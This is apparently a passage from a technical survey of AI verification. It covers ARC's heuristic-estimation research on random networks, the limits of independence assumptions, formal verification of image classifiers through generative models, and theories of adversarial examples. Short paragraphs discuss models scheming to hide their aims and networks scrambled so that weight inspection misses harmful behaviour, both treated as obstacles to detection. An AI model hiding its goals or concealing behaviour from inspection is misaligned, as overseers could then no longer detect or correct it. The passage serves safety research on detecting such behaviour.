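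The team then turned to simpler networks and a more definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has a short explanation that lets a "mechanistic" algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it means that the algorithm never relies on the assumption that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose we presume that a circuit's average output is 0, then find that it gives 1 on a hundred of its 2^n inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n until somebody explains why the circuit gives 1.

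Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that cumulant propagation can reach this goal for networks with random weights. (An MLP is a network made only of MLP layers.) The method works because different neurons in a wide random network are nearly independent. With n neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is only about 1/√n, so the terms the algorithm leaves out are small. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as n grows, so the algorithm has to handle those terms separately. Without that step, the estimates no longer improved with width.

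They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small error, their method is about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the method's squared error was 10 to 100 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers it was about 1,000 times lower, but with eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

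They also estimated the chance that a chosen neuron near the output exceeds a high threshold. Using the same amount of computation as 5,695 random samples, the method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities around two in a million. At such probabilities, an estimate from that many samples is worse than always guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities fell to about two in a hundred million.

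These results are impressive, but they are for random networks, which perform no useful task. Training can create the kind of coordination between weights that the presumption of independence ignores. ARC reported in 2025 that it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer if someone can choose the output weights freely, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order. For example, low-order statistics miss the behaviour of a neuron that fires only when k features are all present. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random.

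The Alignment Research Center has since worked on averages of products of random functions and set up a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's overview from 2026, describes what the method would have to do for a trained network. It argues that because deception would lie in how neurons interact, a method must divide the network into pieces that are simple and can't "conspire". It treats pieces as unable to conspire if they are independent.

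### A thousandfold error

Suppose a network does something dangerous exactly when features a and b are both active, and each is active on one input in a thousand. If we presume independence, both are active on one input in a million, so we expect a thousand dangerous events over a billion inputs. If instead b is active whenever a is, both are active on one input in a thousand, and we expect a million dangerous events.

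A worst-case bound doesn't have this problem. The two features can't both be active more often than either one is, so the probability is between 0 and one in a thousand, however they are related. But the bound is uninformative. If the danger requires ten features instead of two, each still active once in a thousand inputs, the upper limit remains one in a thousand, while presuming independence gives 10^−30. The true probability can be anywhere between the two.

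Testing on random inputs helps only with the larger errors that come from presuming independence. Suppose two features each occur in one of every 1,000 inputs, so that independence would put them together once in a million. If they always occur together, 10,000 random inputs would contain about ten examples, and somebody would probably notice. If they occur together once in 100,000 inputs, ten times as often as presumed, there is a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 inputs contain no examples, and the estimate stays ten times too low. Related features often occur together in real text, so an estimate that starts from independence is likely to be too low in the cases where several related warning signs combine.

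### Misleading arguments

Estimates can also get worse as arguments are added, which can't happen with proofs. Christiano and colleagues describe a sum A + B + C in which each term is 1 or −1. With no information, the estimate is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a valid argument has moved the estimate away from the truth. Someone who chose which terms to reveal could therefore mislead us. Letting two opponents take turns presenting arguments doesn't always help, because each argument on one side may have a larger effect. Christiano and colleagues think that this problem is confined to badly behaved quantities, but it is a real worry for safety, because a developer who wants to release a model has a motive to look harder for some kinds of structure than for others.

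### Limits from logic and cryptography

A broader objection is that we may not be able to find a reason for every surprising regularity. Suppose part of a circuit tests a mathematical conjecture on each input and outputs 0 whenever the conjecture holds for that input. If the conjecture is true, the output is always 0, and explaining this means explaining why the conjecture is true. Some true statements have no proof within a given system of axioms, so no method of explanation is likely to cover everything. A more practical difficulty is that a network could be deliberately scrambled to hide harmful behaviour. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If a network were scrambled in this way, no inspection of its weights would reveal the behaviour.

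ARC accepts the point about scrambling. In its 2026 overview it proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. If training builds the structure step by step, an algorithm that runs alongside should be able to build the explanation the same way. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. On unprovable truths, Christiano and colleagues reply that a heuristic argument has to meet a lower standard than a proof, and that mathematicians have found convincing informal reasons for most of the regularities they have studied closely.

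Finding the right explanations may be harder than showing they exist. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, from a sequence by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises the problem of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. An explanation of limited size has to include the scheming but leave out countless other details, though neither the scheming nor those details contribute to the model's performance in training. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the answers had become much clearer.

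One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would like ARC to take on a less ambitious task than finding a universal theory, which is to test and improve the statistical assumptions that other researchers already make when they analyse models. This seems sensible whether or not the larger plan succeeds. For example, the crosscoder work in the previous section relies on the presumption that most features don't interact, and its measurements showed how badly that can fail.

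### Doubts about formal proof

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticizes the worst-case approach in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for existing verification tools. Many proofs also treat the numbers in a computer as exact, but the computer rounds them at every step, and rounding sometimes causes real faults.

Verifiers can deal with rounding by using interval arithmetic, which always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, making the ranges slightly wider. Network size is a much more serious problem, and ARC agrees. In the post, Hilton calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, which is why ARC looks for estimates instead.

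Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that a proof of safety needs a model of the world and a definition of harm, and neither is itself proved correct. Under one proposal, DNA synthesis machines would verify that each sequence is harmless to people, which would require knowledge of biology that nobody has. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see researchers study particular threats directly, with formal verification as one tool among several.

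This objection applies to presumed independence as well. An estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe also needs a definition of catastrophe and a description of the inputs the model will meet. ARC lists both among the parts of its plan that it has barely begun. It is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, arguing that nature, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. That is reasonable for inputs from ordinary users, but much less so for inputs written to make a model fail.

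## Verifying image classifiers on and off the image manifold

Every worst-case proof starts from a set of inputs that has to be defined mathematically. For an image classifier, the natural choice would be all photographs, but nobody can specify which points of pixel space are photographs, so researchers mostly use one of two substitutes.

### Two sets of images

The first substitute is a small box around one photograph. Each pixel value may change by up to ε, independently of the others, and the verifier must prove that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the box. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) uses such boxes, with ε up to 2/255 of the full brightness range for CIFAR-10. These boxes have 3,072 dimensions, so they don't use the manifold hypothesis. A box around a photograph of a cat contains that photograph with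 faint noise added, but not a photograph of the same cat with its head turned, because turning the head changes many pixels by more than ε.

The second substitute comes from a generative network with a short list of inputs, like the one that generated the basenji pictures. The verifier gives each of these inputs, or hidden numbers, a range and tries to prove that the classifier is right on every picture the generator makes from inputs within these ranges. If G is the generator, z its list of inputs and f the classifier, then f(G(z)) is a longer network with very few inputs, and verifiers can treat it like any other network.

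For the photographs of the cup, the hidden numbers could be the angle, from 0 to 360 degrees, and the brightness, from half to full. Dividing the box of possible values into steps of one degree and one per cent gives 18,000 cells. The pixel box around a single photograph has 16,384 dimensions, and cutting each dimension once would give 2^16,384 cells.

This saving depends on both assumptions behind feature-by-feature analysis. The generator can work from a few hidden numbers only if the images are low-dimensional. Using a box also assumes that the hidden numbers are independent, since a box includes every combination of their values. If the photographer always dims the lamp when the handle faces the camera, the box includes bright photographs with the handle in front, which never occur.

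Including too much is safer than leaving images out. Impossible combinations may make the proof harder, or make it fail, but a finished proof still holds for the combinations that do occur. It doesn't cover images that the generator can't make.

### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's position, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The original camera pictures were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers each, and Katz and colleagues reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels (*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, 2024).

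The generator takes the two position numbers and two hidden numbers, which are meant to capture how the view changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

1. Divide the possible positions into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, let the hidden numbers take any value in their box, and find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce.
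3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat from those cells.

For an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable positions shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stayed there. A separate check of whether the aircraft could leave the runway was inconclusive for some positions near the edge when the aircraft pointed outwards. Without the generator, the cells would have to divide the space of 128 pixel values, and splitting each pixel's range in two would already give about 3 × 10^38 cells.

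The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the guarantee does not extend to other weather or times of day. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the generator's latent inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the ends of the original range often produced flawed images.

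One version of Katz and colleagues' generator made only views from between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on it would not have accounted for the dashes, and nothing in the proof would have shown the omission. To catch such failures, they calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture the generator can make. For the generator they chose, even the worst match only had the edge line at a slightly wrong angle. This check is sensible, but it can find missing views only if the training pictures include them.

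The box also includes sequences that never occur. A rolling aircraft passes the dashes in a regular order, but the proof lets the hidden numbers jump to any value at every step.

### Braking for an obstacle

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this method to a car that must stop before an obstacle, with its initial distance and speed divided into 10,000 cells. The verifier in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* had left 3,868 of these cells undecided. Using the same generator of greyscale images, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464, leaving none undecided. This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, even though the car's state is only two numbers.

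However, this complete answer concerns a generator that imitates the camera poorly. On new frames, the generator scored 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means a perfect match. It got the average brightness about right but lost the structure of the scene.

Akinwande and colleagues also point out that an ordinary generator's latent variables have no physical meaning, so a box of their values doesn't correspond to any clear range of conditions. Their model replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting. On colour frames it scored 0.823, against 0.489 for a generator with about 130 times as many parameters. With it they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all the other cells were still unanalysed.

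The independence assumption is easier to see when the hidden numbers represent named conditions, such as time of day. These conditions stayed fixed during each drive in the training data, but in the proof they may change at every step, 20 times a second, so the car must stop safely even if noon and dusk alternate. The frames also come from a simulator, and no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera.

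### Turning a head

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verified a network that detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young", in photographs of faces. They used an encoder to convert a photograph of a face turned to one side and its mirror image into two short lists of numbers, then drew a straight line between the lists. Pictures generated from points on this line show the head turning from one side to the other, which should not change any of the 40 attributes.

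The line is one-dimensional, but the pictures along it form a curve in pixel space, and the usual verifiers fail on such curves. If a method replaces the curve with a convex region, that region must include the average of the two end pictures, a double exposure like the one of the cup. The convex methods that Mirman and colleagues tested couldn't prove anything.

The verifier instead follows the line through the network. Each ReLU layer turns a straight segment into a chain of shorter ones, so the exact shape can still be computed, but the number of segments can become enormous. The verifier therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and applies interval arithmetic to the boxes. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version called GenProve.

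For the turning head, the verifier proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same along the whole line for each of four generators. A second experiment tested independence directly by adding the hidden direction for "mustache" to a face. The verifier proved that 30 of the 40 attributes never change, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" did change, but it kept its original value on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the line. The proof doesn't show which network is responsible, because the generator may have added a beard along with the mustache, or the detector may have confused the two.

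Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, criticise this use of straight lines between pictures. The faces generated between two faces that point different ways may also change gender, and the pictures generated between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may include one rotated by 90. They also show that moving along one hidden coordinate of an ordinary generator can change several properties of a dog at once, such as which way it faces and whether it is standing.

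Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator so that each property changes smoothly along its own direction, perpendicular to the others. This should reduce mixing, but properties with perpendicular directions can still be correlated or interact. Yuan and colleagues certify one kind of change at a time, so separate proofs for turning the head and closing the eyes don't cover both changes together. They also acknowledge that a generator trained only on faces with closed eyes can't be used to certify anything about faces with open eyes.

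### Splitting a proof into features

A proof contains ranges for thousands of neurons, so it can be as hard to understand as the network. Banerjee and colleagues split the proof up at the last hidden layer. Each neuron there has a proof feature, which is the range the verifier allows for that neuron over the whole box of inputs.

The next step is linear, so each neuron's contribution to the final scores simply adds to the others. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by

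2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where x₁ lies between 1 and 2, x₂ between 0 and 0.5, and x₃ between 0 and 1. The smallest possible lead is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so the class is certain. Banerjee and colleagues score each feature by the size of its weight times its largest possible absolute value, which gives 4, 0.5 and 0.1. They then remove low-scoring features, by setting their weights to zero, for as long as the verifier can still prove the result. Here x₁ alone is enough, with a smallest lead of 2.

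For networks trained in several ways on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the proofs needed between 2 and 11 features on average, although the last hidden layers had 100 to 1,000 neurons. Five or fewer features were enough in 3,058 of 4,496 proofs. Different verifiers gave the same top feature more than 95 per cent of the time.

A proof about the original network has to account for all of its neurons. In the example, removing x₂ made the correct class's lead look larger, because x₂ counts against that class. A proof that uses only five features therefore applies only to the trimmed network. The small number of features is useful mainly because a person can examine the ones that matter most.

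Banerjee and colleagues traced the top features back to the pixels and found that a valid proof can depend on the wrong part of a picture. In networks with ordinary training, the top feature responded partly to the background. Networks trained to make robustness easy to prove ignored most of the background but also missed parts of the object. The method is limited by its underlying verifiers, which can't yet handle large classifiers.

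### Images that no photographer would take

A network also classifies inputs that are far from any photograph. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, studies those inputs through a network's perceptual manifold for a class. This is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with confidence above some threshold, usually 90 per cent, whether or not they look like anything to a person.

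They sampled this set by starting from an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the network's confidence in a class such as "cat", stopping as soon as the confidence passed the threshold. For an ordinary classifier, the result still looked like noise.

They then measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. One was TwoNN, the method based on nearest neighbours. The other was the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the samples spread over. If the variances along the perpendicular directions of greatest spread are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it equals

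(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, this is 10. If the other 3,062 directions each have a thousandth of that variance, it rises only to about 17, so faint noise has little effect.

For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the participation ratio of a class was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. TwoNN gave at least 500 for the network's class and about 20 for the natural images. Larger networks trained on larger pictures gave similar results. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, even the perceptual manifold of a string of random letters filled most of the 150,528 dimensions.

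### Why a high dimension brings classes close together

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for people to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli propose that such images exist because each class fills so much of pixel space that every image is close to every class. They illustrate this with a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space.

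Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and pick a random image x and a random centre c for the ellipsoid. In each coordinate, the difference between x and c has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so nothing reduces the gap there, and these directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, x is typically √(d/6) from the centre. If R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid, only the part beyond R remains. Altogether,

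expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second is zero unless the ellipsoid's average radius is less than 1.8. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512, so a random image is almost as far from a 20-dimensional class as it is from another random image.

In the simulations, the ellipsoid's radii ranged from 6 to 30. With d = 3,072, the squared distance fell to about 50, while the formula gives only about 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball, which has no short axes to keep points outside.

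The toy model explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The standard test for CIFAR-10 allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, so the squared length of the change is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. A distance of 50 is far beyond that, so real classifiers must have regions that come much closer to ordinary images than these ellipsoids do.

### The trend across networks

If the explanation is right, networks that better resist small changes to their input should have lower-dimensional classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured resistance by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a set of strong attacks that can change each pixel by up to 8/255.

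The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to lower it. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above the value of 10 for natural images. The squared distance from random noise to a class rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional classes to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly smaller and followed the same pattern.

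The samples also differed between networks. In a network with 43 per cent robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and the samples for these three classes were recognisable as the animals.

### What the dimension measures

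The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on how the researchers found the samples. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

The samples from the standard classifier are spread out almost exactly like the noise they started from, as we would expect if the search hardly had to move them. This shows that nearly every noise image is close to the class, which is remarkable. But the samples come from the part of the class nearest to the noise and may not represent the rest.

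This also weakens the second test. If a search moves each image only a short way, the samples keep the spread of the noise, so the measured dimension is high. If it has to move them far, towards a few shared patterns, the measured dimension falls. So the method itself produces part of the link between short distances and high dimension.

The strict dimension wouldn't distinguish the networks. Confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image above the threshold stays above it after any sufficiently small change. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. So does the set of images that people would call cats, since a picture of a cat with faint noise still shows a cat. These sets differ in how far they extend in each direction. People would also accept drawings and grainy copies as members of a class, not only natural photographs,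 so the gap between 10 and 3,060 exaggerates the difference between people and networks.

The 90 per cent confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Ordinary networks are often at least 95 per cent confident on test images, while robust networks are usually 60 to 70 per cent confident when they are right. The threshold therefore includes typical images for ordinary networks but only extreme ones for robust networks.

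An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. It cut through pixel space with random flat slices and searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to a given class with at least 50 per cent confidence. In three dimensions, two random flat shapes reliably meet only if their dimensions add up to at least 3, so a line and a plane nearly always meet but two lines don't. In the same way, if 50-dimensional slices reliably meet a class in a 3,072-dimensional space, the class has an effective dimension of about 3,022.

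Every CIFAR-10 class measured in a well-trained network had more than 3,000 dimensions. The dimension was higher in networks that were wider, trained on more images, or more robust to random noise and other corruptions. It was lower when the labels were random.

The two studies measured different kinds of robustness, since random noise is much easier to cope with than a change chosen to do harm. The slices also measure how large a class looks from the starting image, so a tiny ball in all 3,072 dimensions would get a low score because it would be hard to hit. Combining several networks lowered the dimension but improved accuracy, contrary to the general trend that Fort and colleagues found. Dimension alone seems unlikely to determine whether a classifier is robust.

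### Other explanations of adversarial examples

One older explanation is that networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1. If each pixel changes by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 9.6. If the changes have random directions, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.17. This is the difference between a worst-case bound and presumed independence from the previous section, and here an attacker makes the worst case happen. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli object that attacks work better when they adjust an image in several steps than when they change it once, which suggests that the network's curvature matters too.

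Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people can't see, so changing these patterns changes the network's answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* replies that robust networks shrink the whole perceptual manifold instead of just ignoring certain patterns. Both explanations could easily be true, since a network that relied on fewer invisible patterns would probably accept fewer strange images.

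A third explanation of adversarial examples fits the manifold picture most closely. A network is trained only on images on or near the manifold, so its behaviour elsewhere is arbitrary, and a small step off the manifold is enough to break it. This explanation is incomplete, because researchers have also found adversarial examples on the manifold. A proof over a box of generator inputs could rule those out, at least among images the generator can make, but not the ones just off the manifold.

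Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of specification by allowing small pixel changes on top of the generator's variation. That would suit the looser form of the manifold hypothesis, but it would also bring back the thousands of dimensions that the generator removed.
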